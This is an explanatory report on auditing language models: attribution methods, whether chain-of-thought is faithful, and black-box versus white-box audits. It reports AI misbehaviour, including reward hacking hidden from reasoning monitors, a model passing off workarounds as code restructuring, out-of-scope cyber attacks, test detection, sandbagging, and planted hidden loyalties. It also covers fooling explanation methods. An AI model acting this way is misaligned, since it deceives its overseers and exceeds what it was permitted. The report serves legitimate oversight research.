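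Shapley values also become expensive quickly. If the API returns log-probabilities, the auditor needs only one call for each set of phrases, or eight in all. Otherwise, the auditor must use the fraction of sampled answers that are "approve". *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) gives this substitute for models such as Claude. The fraction's standard error is √(p(1 − p)/m), where p is the true chance of "approve" and m is the number of samples. With 100 samples and a chance of one half, it is 0.05. Eight sets therefore take 800 calls, and A's share would have a standard error of about 0.03. A prompt with 20 phrases has 1,048,576 sets and would take about 105 million calls, which would cost about $200,000 at the price Liu and colleagues give for GPT-4o.

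Asking the model to state its own probability would take fewer queries, but *Interpretable Probability Estimation with LLMs via Shapley Reconstruction* (2026) points out that the stated number can differ from the probability the network gives to the answer. Log-probabilities are also less useful for a model that writes reasoning text first, because the chance of "approve" then depends on which reasoning the model happens to write, so the auditor has to sample responses anyway.

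Software such as Kernel SHAP estimates the shares from a sample of the sets. Other programs look for groups of words that matter together, which Shapley values do not show separately. SPEX, for example, needs about 20,000 model runs to explain an input with 100 parts. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced that number by a factor of about ten. When a large group of words matters together, smaller groups within it usually matter too, and the program uses this pattern to find the large groups with fewer runs. Its explanations predicted the output for new masked inputs roughly 15% to 25% better than explanations that add up separate effects. But the tests used small open models and numerical scores that a text-only API does not return.

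### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation identifies a small change to the input that would have changed the output. In the loan example, changing "permanent job" to "temporary job" might turn most approvals into refusals. The auditor searches for the prompt x′ that is closest to the original prompt x while producing a different answer. People have to decide what "closest" means, and several equally small changes may work.

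Counterfactuals suit closed models well because the altered prompts can look like ordinary requests. They can also give direct evidence of cause and effect. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi et al., 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions. The models answered 86% to 92% of the unaltered questions correctly. When the researchers added a hint that a particular wrong option was correct, the models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. The hint clearly caused most of these errors, and the researchers could establish this without access to the models' internals.

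Small effects take more calls to measure. Suppose an auditor changes only the applicant's name and the approval rate falls from 50% to 45%. Measuring this gap with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 5,000 calls for each version of the prompt. The auditor could spread the calls over many different applications, which would also show whether the effect holds across them.

The auditor must avoid changing two things at once. A name can suggest sex, age and ethnicity, so swapping one name for another does not show which of these the model responded to. Casper and colleagues warn that, for reasons like this, many black-box methods for producing counterfactuals do not reliably identify causes. A counterfactual also shows only the effect of editing the prompt, not the effect of a change in the applicant's life. Someone who gets a permanent job will probably also have a higher income,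 which the bank would include in its next prompt.

### Methods that need the network

**Gradient attribution** measures how fast the output changes as the input changes. The software computes the gradient of the answer's log-probability with respect to each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token, and often multiplies the gradient by the embedding to get the token's score. One forward and one backward pass through the network score every token in the prompt, so the method is much faster than removing tokens one by one. It does not work through an ordinary API, which accepts only whole tokens and returns no gradients.

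A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, while removing a phrase is a large change. Integrated gradients, a common refinement, averages the gradient along a path from a blank input to the real one. Access to gradients doesn't guarantee a good explanation. Basu and Chakraborty used deletion to test gradient and attention scores on seven open models and four English tasks. The top-ranked words did worse than random words in 18 of the 56 combinations of method, model and task. Most of these failures involved gradients, which often gave the highest scores to words such as "a" at the start of a sentence.

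**Probes** test whether a network's activations contain particular information. A researcher collects the activations h for many labelled prompts and trains a small classifier on them, often of the form σ(w·h + b), where σ turns any number into a probability. Casper and colleagues describe an auditor who suspects that a model panders to its users' politics. Sending the model prompts from conservative and liberal users could reveal pandering, but could not rule it out for prompts the auditor did not try. If no classifier could tell a user's politics from the activations, the model would lack the information it needs to pander.

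This is a good argument in principle, but a failed probe may just be too simple to find the information. A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information it contains. A probe might detect the loan applicant's citizenship perfectly even if the model's decisions don't depend on citizenship.

**Sparse autoencoders** look for concepts that nobody has specified in advance. A researcher trains a second, smaller network to rewrite each list of activations h as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

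h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_md_m

Each d is a fixed direction in the space of activations, each f is the strength of one "feature" for the current input, and b is a constant. Training penalises errors in the sum and the total strength of the features, so most f values are zero for any one input. The researcher reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and gives the feature a label, such as "employment status".

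The feature labels are human interpretations, and the dictionary of features is not unique. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that retraining the same kind of autoencoder from a different random start can produce rather different features. A feature might also follow employment status closely without affecting the loan decision.

**Activation patching** tests whether activations affect the output. A researcher runs the model on the full loan prompt and stores its activations. She then replaces phrase A with another phrase of the same length and runs the model again, and the chance of "approve" falls to 0.30. She runs the altered prompt once more, this time copying in the stored activations from one layer at one position. If the chance of "approve" returns almost to 0.80, those activations carry most of what phrase A contributes. Repeating this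 for each layer and position can show where the information travels in the network. Patching could also expose the model that favours citizens, if the activations that restore approval represent citizenship.

**Steering** changes a model's activations while it runs, replacing h with h + αv, where v is a chosen direction and α sets the strength. Researchers often find v by subtracting the average activations for one set of prompts from the average for another, such as prompts about citizens and non-citizens. If steering towards "citizen" raises the approval rate while the prompt stays the same, the direction can influence the decision. But a large α can push the network into a state that no real prompt would produce, so a successful result does not prove that the model normally uses the direction.

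Probes and sparse autoencoders need copies of the activations, while patching and steering need to change them. The "de facto" white-box access that Casper and colleagues describe would be enough for all four.

### Explaining a closed model with an open one

Two studies tested whether an explanation of an open model also holds for a closed one, and their results seem to conflict.

Liu and colleagues made LIME and Kernel SHAP explanations with small open models, then used those explanations to predict how GPT-4o would respond to altered prompts. They first tested a sample of prompts to check that the small model matched GPT-4o closely enough, and they used its explanation only when both models gave the same answer. The predictions were over 90% as accurate as those from explanations of GPT-4o itself, for as little as 11% of the cost.

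The explanations also helped repair flawed prompts. The researchers added misleading examples to GPT-4o's prompts until its accuracy at judging film reviews fell below 80%, then removed the examples that an explanation identified as harmful. Accuracy rose to 94.0% with explanations of the open model and to 94.2% with explanations of GPT-4o. Removing random examples raised it to only 87.1%.

Chlenski and colleagues, at Meta, applied a stricter test. They gave eleven models yes-or-no questions about short passages, removed one sentence at a time, and measured how much each removal changed the log-odds, the logarithm of P(yes)/P(no). An outsider can calculate the log-odds from two log-probabilities. The log-odds are also an exact linear function of the activations in the last layer. The researchers had to leave out Claude and GPT-5 because neither returns log-probabilities.

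The researchers compared models by r², the share of the variation in one model's numbers that the other model's numbers account for. Between open and closed models, the median r² was 0.67 for the log-odds of the answers but 0.40 for the effects of removing sentences. So two models may agree on an answer while relying on different parts of the passage. When the researchers removed single words, the median r² for the effects was 0.17 across all pairs of models.

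The studies appear to conflict mainly because they asked different questions. Liu and colleagues asked whether an explanation predicts the closed model's answer, which can stay the same even if the sizes of the effects differ a lot. They also excluded prompts on which the models disagreed. When Chlenski and colleagues looked only at questions both models answered correctly, agreement on the effects of sentences rose to a median r² of 0.51 to 0.56, higher than agreement on the log-odds themselves.

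An open model is better at predicting which sentence most influences a closed model when the closed model relies heavily on one sentence. For the third of prompts where the open model Qwen 2.5-14B found the strongest support in a single sentence, it identified GPT-4o's most influential sentence 82% of the time. For the rest it was right 47% of the time, and guessing would have been right 29% of the time. An auditor could use an open model to decide which sentences to test first, then confirm the result on the closed model with a few calls.

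The two models could still have different internal mechanisms. Attention patterns, which show how much the network draws on each token, were very similar across the open models, with a median r² of 0.90. But they predicted almost nothing about which sentences affected the answer.

### How a company could fool an explanation

Explanations can mislead even when everyone is honest, but a company could also design a model to produce misleading ones. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier that does this. LIME and SHAP explain a model by testing it on altered inputs, which often look different from real ones. The classifier uses that difference to make biased decisions on inputs that look real, for example by using a defendant's race, and to rely on a harmless feature for the rest. The explanation then names the harmless feature, even though the classifier's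 decisions about real people are biased.

The attack works because the explanation method mostly tests behaviour that real users never encounter. A company that runs a closed model is well placed to do this because it controls the software that receives each prompt and may already send different prompts to different models. Slack and colleagues showed that the deception is possible, but not that any provider practises it. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence and tests it on the COMPAS data. Auditors can also make the attack harder by using realistic counterfactuals, such as complete loan applications that differ in one detail, because the provider cannot easily tell these from ordinary requests.

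### The dispute over after-the-fact explanations

LIME, Shapley values and saliency maps (which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the output) are post hoc explanations. People produce them after the model has answered, and they only approximate its computation. People in medicine have argued over whether they are worth having.

Rudin argues that a post hoc explanation must be wrong, because a completely faithful one would equal the original model, which nobody would then need. Boris Babic and colleagues call such explanations "fool's gold" that gives doctors only the appearance of understanding. Hatherley and colleagues, who defend these explanations, acknowledge some evidence for this view. In one study, explanation methods produced reassuring explanations for untrained models. In another, people reported similar trust in a system whether its explanations were real or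 empty. Some teams of people and AI systems performed worse with explanations than without them.

Hatherley and colleagues reply that an explanation can be useful without copying the model's computation. In a study by Julian Senoner and colleagues, radiologists who used an AI system to find lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the system provided saliency maps. They were also more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. Another experiment found that explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its input. Hatherley and colleagues add that doctors' explanations of their judgements often do not match how they reached those judgements, yet patients and colleagues rely on the explanations.

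Rudin's argument proves less than it seems to, because an incomplete explanation can still be true. A's share of 0.40 doesn't describe any of the model's computation, but it correctly summarizes eight measurements. It becomes misleading if the bank presents it as the model's reason for approving the loan. The comparison with doctors is also weaker than it looks, because a colleague can question a doctor further and a hospital can hold the doctor responsible for a mistake.

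The radiology result is good evidence that explanations can help experts catch errors, but it may not apply to closed language models. Saliency maps usually require gradients, which a hospital cannot compute when it uses a model through an API. The hospital would have to test whether explanations from LIME or counterfactuals also help its staff catch errors, ideally against a control group that receives meaningless explanations.

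How faithful an explanation must be also depends on its purpose. A radiologist needs help deciding when to trust the system, and a hospital can measure whether explanations help by counting correct diagnoses. A patient appealing a refusal of treatment needs to know what caused the refusal, because an explanation that names the wrong factor could lead her to contest the wrong thing.

The table shows the access that each method needs and what it can establish.

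| Method | Text-only API | API with log-probabilities | Internal access needed | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing parts of the prompt | Yes, with repeated sampling | Yes, with few calls | None | Whether the output depends on a part of this prompt |
| LIME | Yes, often with 1,000 calls or more | Yes, with less noise | None | A simple formula for behaviour near this prompt |
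| Shapley values | Yes, for short prompts or as estimates | Yes, but exact values still need every subset | None | Each part's share of the change in output |
| Counterfactuals | Yes | Yes, and small effects are easier to measure | None | That a particular change to the prompt changes the output |
| Gradient attribution | No | No | Gradients | Which tokens the output is most sensitive to |
| Probes | No | No | Copies of activations | Whether the activations contain particular information |
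| Sparse autoencoders | No | No | Copies of many activations | Which candidate concepts are active |
| Activation patching | No | No | Ability to read and replace activations | Whether particular activations affect the output |
| Steering | No | No | Ability to change activations | Whether a direction in the activations can influence the output |

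## Does a model's written reasoning show how it reached its answer?

A model's written reasoning shows some of what influenced its answer but often leaves out other influences. Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards outputs that reach a good result, and the models learn to write working notes before they answer. Anyone can read these notes without access to the weights. If they were a faithful explanation, readers could learn how a model reached its answer without having to inspect or interpret its internals.

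There is good reason to expect a model's written reasoning to be informative, because the network takes each token it writes as input for the next, so a written intermediate result can affect everything that follows. Some problems are too long for one pass through the layers, and the model can solve them only by writing down steps. But the network also does a great deal of computation in its activations between tokens, and none of this appears in the text. It could reach an answer there and then write an argument for it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites research that used probes to find such "reasoning theater", where models reached an answer early but kept writing as if they were still working it out.

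### Who can read the reasoning

Open-weight reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and the Allen Institute's OLMo-Think, show their full reasoning text. The leading closed models do not, mainly because rivals could train on it. According to Google's developer page *Gemini thinking*, the Gemini API returns only the final output by default and adds a summary of the reasoning on request. Anthropic does the same for Claude Haiku 5.5. OpenAI has hidden the full text since its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, and has offered summaries instead.

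Some external evaluators can read a model's raw reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports findings by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) that draw on Astra's raw reasoning text. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had access to a near-final version for three days and could see its reasoning for two of them. Apollo couldn't see the reasoning of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5. Few people outside the companies read this material at length. The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug* introduces Apollo's Bronson Schoen as someone who has probably read more of it than anyone else.

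### Tests with planted hints

Researchers usually test faithfulness by planting a hint in a question and checking whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint when it changes the answer. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known version in 2025. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer, such as a remark that an expert favoured it. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. The unfaithful explanations were longer on average than the faithful ones.

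In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, including several from late 2025 and early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints swayed the answer in 10,276 runs, about 29% of those that contained one. In these runs, the rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did.

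The higher rates are encouraging, but they depend partly on how acknowledgements are counted. Young used a keyword search followed by a panel of three language models to decide whether a text acknowledged a hint. When he applied three classification methods to the same cases, the overall rate varied by 12.9 percentage points. For hints that appealed to someone's opinion, agreement between methods was as low as 0.06, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It is not obvious whether a text acknowledges a hint if it mentions a professor's opinion, dismisses it and still ends with the professor's answer.

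How often a model mentions the hints that sway it matters most when a reader finds no mention of a hint. Suppose a hint sways 300 of 1,000 answers, and the model mentions it only when it has an effect. If the model mentions the hint in 40% of those cases, 880 texts don't mention it, and the hint swayed 180 of those answers. The lack of a mention then lowers the chance that the hint mattered from 30% to only about 20%. If the model mentions the hint in 90% of those cases, the lack of a mention lowers the chance to about 4%. A reader of a closed model's reasoning usually doesn't know which rate applies.

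How often a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the kind of hint. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. In his own tests, models acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency only 35.5% of the time. An average over many kinds of hint can therefore differ greatly from the rate for the one influence an auditor cares about.

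Planted hints are artificial, and unfaithful reasoning appears to be rarer without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" in separate conversations. Models sometimes answered yes to both, with a plausible argument each time. The rate of this rationalisation ranged from 0.04% to 13% across models. These figures are not directly comparable with those from the hint tests, which count only cases where the hint changed the answer. The paired questions also detect only biases strong enough to produce a contradiction, so a model could pass and still omit from its written reasoning something that influenced its answer.

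### When training changes what the model writes

Training can make reasoning text less informative without improving the behaviour it describes. Developers are especially worried about reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward through an unintended shortcut, such as making a program pass its tests without doing the job. Models often mention the shortcut in their reasoning, so developers may be tempted to penalise reasoning that mentions it. OpenAI's March 2025 paper *CoT Monitoring* found that a little training with this penalty could improve behaviour, but with too much, models kept taking shortcuts and stopped revealing their intentions.

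Google later did something similar by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the reasoning text. Words related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent, but the share of its shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. According to Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the run was small and not part of any production model, and signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions increased by 26% during training. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

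Someone who saw only the text would have taken the 61% fall in talk of hacking as a sign that the model had become safer, but the solutions suggest that hacking became more common. A reader who flagged every shortcut the text mentioned would have caught about 89% of the model's shortcuts at the start and 64% at the end, without being able to tell that the share had fallen. Google could compare the text with the solutions. It also knew that training included the penalty, which a closed model's users cannot learn from its output.

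OpenAI and Anthropic have had accidents like Google's. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* discloses that OpenAI graded reasoning text in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no clear reduction in how much the text revealed, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic did the same in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and that this was at least the company's second such incident.

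Reasoning text can become unfaithful even when training does not grade it. Golechha, Black and Bloom, at the UK's AISI, trained open models in a coding environment with known loopholes, and the models learned to use the loopholes despite being told not to. The reasoning reflected the cheating in a run without a KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting far from its original token probabilities, but not in a run with one. One plausible reason is that the original model rarely wrote about cheating, so the penalty discouraged such text. This was a small follow-up experiment, but it suggests that an ordinary training setting can affect how much the reasoning reveals.

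### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra writes out less of its reasoning than OpenAI's earlier models. In the week of its release, The Information reported that Astra used a technique called recurrent depth. A network with recurrent depth passes its activations through some of the same layers several times before it produces a token, so it can do more computation per token without writing out the extra computation. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) explains that the technique saves computing power but makes it much harder for people to monitor what a model is doing. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic has some alignment problems* that, according to the original report, nobody had yet observed such a problem with Astra in practice.

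OpenAI disputes the report. TNW (2026) quotes its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as wanting to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". The company told Axios that Astra's reasoning has not moved into a hidden layer, according to *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026). It said the model writes out less of its reasoning than before, but that this was not intended. "Hidden layer" is a loose phrase, because every language model does most of its computation in layers that users never see. The disagreement is about whether OpenAI changed the design to move more of the work into those layers.

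OpenAI's system card confirms the effect but not the alleged cause. OpenAI measured the effect by asking a second model, the monitor, to judge what Astra had done from the reasoning text alone, the actions and outputs alone, or both. It scored the monitor by multiplying the share of positive cases detected by the share of negative cases correctly cleared, so a monitor that flagged everything would score zero. When the monitor read only the reasoning, it did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most text lengths. Most of the gap arose because Astra's reasoning texts were shorter and more often empty or nearly empty.

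In some tests the gap remained even when the texts were equally long. One set of health questions included a patient's opinion, much like the planted hints in Chen's study. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the model's reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. Astra's final answers, however, cited the opinion more often than Sol's did, so in this test the answers were a better guide to the opinion's influence than the reasoning was. In coding tasks that could not be completed honestly, Astra tended to describe its workaround as ordinary code restructuring, whereas Sol more often wrote that it was bypassing a constraint.

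Astra can also change its reasoning text on request. OpenAI gave models exam questions with instructions about their reasoning, such as to avoid certain words. Among texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. When Astra was asked which official had a certain nickname and told to think about anything else, it gave the correct answer after writing about sunlight on a wooden desk, which had nothing to do with how it reached that answer. Cheng reports that Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro scores even higher on this kind of test, which did not exist when that model came out.

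OpenAI is "quite confident" that changes in its architecture do not explain this increase in control, and "fairly confident" that it did not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning text. Control increased during reinforcement learning, along with the ability to solve problems without writing anything. UK AISI's tests suggest that the length of task Astra can handle without reasoning text may have grown about tenfold. Recurrent depth could produce such a gain, but so could a larger network or better training. OpenAI's statement about architecture covers only the control of reasoning text, so it does not settle whether Astra uses recurrent depth, and outsiders cannot check because the design is secret.

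The company released Astra partly because other tests suggested that it behaves better. On 54,218 simulated coding tasks, a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Some of this difference could arise because Astra is harder to monitor, just as fewer mentions of hacking misled readers in Google's run. This is a greater concern for subtle misbehaviour, such as deliberately doing poorly on a safety test, because the actions alone may look like an honest mistake. A monitor can recognise conspicuous actions, such as deleting someone's data, without any reasoning text.

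### Why incomplete reasoning is still useful

Reasoning text can be useful evidence even when it is incomplete. If a model writes that it will fake a test result and then does so, the text is strong evidence that the result was not an accident. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. In the Astra tests, monitors that could read the reasoning still did substantially better than those that could not. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning it needs for a hard problem inside unrelated text. If that holds, the text is most informative on tasks that the model cannot do without written reasoning, and least informative on easy ones, such as recalling a nickname.

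UK AISI's tests of Astra show how raw reasoning text can help evaluators interpret a model's behaviour. In simulated cybersecurity exercises, Astra sometimes attacked targets outside the permitted scope. It often asked for permission first, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies. In some of these cases it had written in its reasoning that the replies were automated, which makes a simple misunderstanding less likely. It also wrote that the exercise might be simulated, so it is unclear whether it would do the same in a real system. Apollo found explicit signs that Astra recognised a test in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. Without the reasoning text, Apollo would have had weaker grounds for discounting those results.

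This evidence may not last. According to Mills, Pachocki told reporters that monitoring models' thoughts will keep getting harder. *Astra is hard to monitor* predicts that in a year such monitoring will very probably be unable to do the job companies now use it for. The Stack quotes Tomek Korbak of OpenAI as saying that this kind of monitoring "has no good substitute now".

Most users get a summary of the reasoning text, which leaves out much of the useful detail, such as abandoned attempts and exact wording. For example, "bypassing the constraint" and "restructuring the code" could both become "changed the code". The summary may also omit a passing mention of a hint. In Young's study, a keyword search found such mentions in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so someone without the reasoning would miss most of them. A good summary could preserve these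 mentions, but a user cannot check it against the original. The summary may also misrepresent the reasoning text, which may itself misrepresent the model's computation.

Summaries also make it harder to correct ordinary mistakes. In *Massive Regression*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user complained that after Google replaced Gemini's full reasoning with summaries, users could no longer spot and correct the model's wrong assumptions. The user put too much trust in the full reasoning by believing it showed what the model "truly thinks", but it often makes a misread instruction obvious. Someone who has only a summary can still test whether part of the prompt influenced the answer by removing that part and seeing if the answer changes. This works even if the model never mentions the influence, but the person has to suspect it first.

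## How much does access to a model's internals add?

In most direct comparisons so far, well-designed tests of a model's outputs have found hidden problems about as often as methods that read its activations or weights, or more often. Researchers have still found some things by examining internals that simple output tests missed. But nearly all of this evidence comes from problems that researchers planted in small or mid-sized models, and the experiments did not test some of the main uses of internal access.

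### The case against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor with only black-box access cannot do a rigorous job, mainly because the number of tests is finite. Testing can reveal failures but can't prove that there are none. It can, however, limit how high the failure rate is likely to be. If a model fails on a share p of requests, the chance that n random requests all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is below 5% when p is above about 3/n. An auditor who sees no failures in 10,000 random requests can therefore be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. At a rate just under that, a service that answers 100 million requests a day could still fail about 30,000 times a day.

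This calculation assumes that the test requests resemble users' requests, so it offers little protection against failures with a rare trigger. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), five black-box techniques never detected a loyalty planted in a model unless the auditor knew whom the model served.

Black-box auditors also cannot test the parts of a system separately, so they may not know whether the model or a filter refused a dangerous request. The difference matters if someone steals the weights, because the thief gets the model without the filter.

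The causes of a failure also stay hidden, which makes the failure harder to fix. A developer can train the model on the bad answers an auditor found, but this may correct only those cases. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which a small amount of fine-tuning on harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. A developer who knows what the auditor will ask can also change the answers to those questions without fixing the underlying flaw.

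White-box access also allows fine-tuning and gradient-based attacks. Researchers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by running gradient searches on open models, then trying the resulting attacks on the closed ones. This is evidence that gradients are useful, but it also means outsiders can get some of the benefit without the closed model's weights.

For now, the argument about finite tests also applies to white-box audits. An auditor who fully understood a network's computation could rule out whole classes of failure, but Casper and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has managed such an analysis at scale. An auditor who reads only some activations on some prompts can still miss a failure.

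### The case for black-box testing as a minimum

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that every auditor should have at least black-box access, because a model's outputs are direct evidence of how it behaves. The paper compares this with access to the training data, the training procedure or the model's design without its weights, any of which can lead to many different models. For example, two networks that learned from the same data may be equally accurate but differ in how they treat women, so an auditor who has only the data cannot tell how a particular network behaves.

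Black-box tests also have practical advantages. The same test works on any model that takes the same kind of input, even after the company redesigns the model. The company does not have to reveal trade secrets, and the auditor can test situations that have not happened yet. Testing a company's human recruiters this way would take a lot of their time, and they could pretend to be fairer than they are.

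An AI system can also behave differently under test. An auditor's results apply to ordinary users only if the provider gives auditors and users the same system and the model does not change its behaviour when it detects a test. This is a serious limitation, because GPT-6 Astra often detected Apollo's tests.

Cen and Alur acknowledge that black-box access is not always enough, because it reveals nothing about a developer's intentions or practices. They give the example of Facebook, which around 2017 gave emotional reactions five times as much weight as likes when it ranked posts. The company's researchers later found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An earlier audit of the ranking objective might have led the company to reconsider it.

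The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Casper and colleagues want auditors to keep testing outputs, which anyone with the weights can do by running the model. The important question for policy is how much more an auditor finds with access to the internals than without it.

### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested this on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. They trained each version to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some versions flatter every user, some subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers but treat everyone else normally.

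The researchers trained four versions of the model for each behaviour, two on example conversations and two on invented documents that describe the behaviour. They then trained all the models not to confess, using a stronger method for one of each pair.

The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. Each attempt ended with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and counted as a success if any of them was right. The agent made 16 attempts on each model with each tool.

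With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using any internals. It had a second language model write up to 100 varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text instead of as a conversation. A similar tool had the audited model write the user's next message (53.2%), and another supplied the first words of the audited model's answer (51.6%). When the agent had to write the prompts itself, these techniques did no better than chat, so most of the benefit came from having another model write many different prompts.

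The researchers also tried five tools that use internals, and the results depended heavily on how they had trained the audited model.

| How the model learned its behaviour | Training against confession | Internal tools, on average | Black-box tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | 46.9%, against 40.2% with chat alone | 86.6% with text completion |
| Documents | Stronger | 3.5 points worse than chat alone | 82.6% with text completion |
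| Conversations | Weaker | About the same as chat alone, at 34% | Modest gains |
| Conversations | Stronger | 3.8 points worse than chat alone | At most 2.1 points better than chat alone |

Text completion probably did so well on the first two groups because those models had learned their behaviour from documents, and the tool gets them to produce more text of that kind. The averages for internal tools also combine very different results. Steering the model towards honesty reduced success across all models from 35.5% to 22.3%. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words, did better than chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours.

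Internal tools made a large difference in a few cases. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a user discussed specific legislation. In the group with documents and weaker training, the agent identified this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. The autoencoder helped by pointing the agent to features related to AI policy. Two of the black-box tools led to 15 successes each. None of the internal tools helped the agent find the bias towards Anthropic's researchers. The tool that generated user messages revealed it in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, because the invented users kept saying that they worked at Anthropic.

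### Why good tools did not help the agent

Several tools produced useful evidence that the agent failed to use. When the agent could request text completions but had to write the openings itself, it requested none in two thirds of its attempts.

Other tools distracted the agent. Models that the researchers steered towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, and the agent spent its time investigating them. The agent also relied too much on summaries from Petri, an automated program that tests models in many conversations. After reading them, it questioned the model about a third as often as it did with chat alone, and its success rate fell to 30.9%.

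The agent also had trouble turning clues into hypotheses. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected test results without solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder found a good clue, features about the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent responded by asking general questions about puzzles and code. A person who already knows the answer can easily see why such a clue matters, so a tool may look more useful in a demonstration than it is in an investigation.

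AuditBench therefore tests tools as used by a particular agent, and Claude Haiku 4.5 is much weaker than the best models of late 2026. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may need less help. The comparison also favoured the black-box tools in one respect. The agent could give the second language model a hint about what to write, but three of the five internal tools returned results only from the same 50 general prompts. An agent that suspected a bias about legislation could not use them to see the activations for a prompt about legislation.

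### Black-box tools that an API may not allow

The best black-box tools require more control than an ordinary chat service gives. Sheshadri and colleagues say their chat-only condition, which had a 35.5% success rate, is similar to what most language model APIs offer. To use the other tools, an auditor must be able to send text without the usual markers for user and assistant, have the model write the user's message, or begin the model's answer for it.

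None of this is possible unless the provider's software allows it. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) counts continuing a half-written user message as a black-box method but describes it as a non-standard form of access. An outsider who can only chat with a closed model should therefore expect results closer to 35.5% than to 58.0%. Offering these controls to vetted auditors would be an easy improvement, because the provider would not have to show them any weights or activations.

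### Secrets in the activations

Cywiński and colleagues looked for facts that a model knows but will not state. They trained one group of models to give advice that fits a user of a particular gender while denying that they knew the user's gender. They trained a second group to hint at a secret word, and a third to follow coded instructions without revealing them. A smaller language model then tried to guess the secret from the trained model's answers, with or without extra information.

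One internal method was the logit lens, which applies the network's final step to activations from a middle layer to see which tokens rank highest at that point in the computation. In one example, a model wrote that it had no information about the user's gender while its activations pointed strongly to "female".

On ordinary questions, the logit lens and sparse autoencoders made the guesses more accurate in most settings. The same information from the models before they were trained on the secret generally did not help. This is good evidence that the activations contained the secret and that the two methods could extract it.

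But Cywiński and colleagues got the best results from black-box methods. When they asked for the secret directly, the guesser succeeded more than 90% of the time for gender and coded instructions if they supplied the start of the answer or had the model write the user's message. The internal methods helped less, perhaps because a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so the secret may not appear in the activations at that moment. No method worked well on direct questions about the secret word, though combining some of them helped.

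Models that deliberately do badly on tests may be harder to catch without access to their internals. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a team tried to identify such models, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access was not enough. The exercise involved only one team and ten planted models, so it cannot show how often black-box access or access to internals would succeed.

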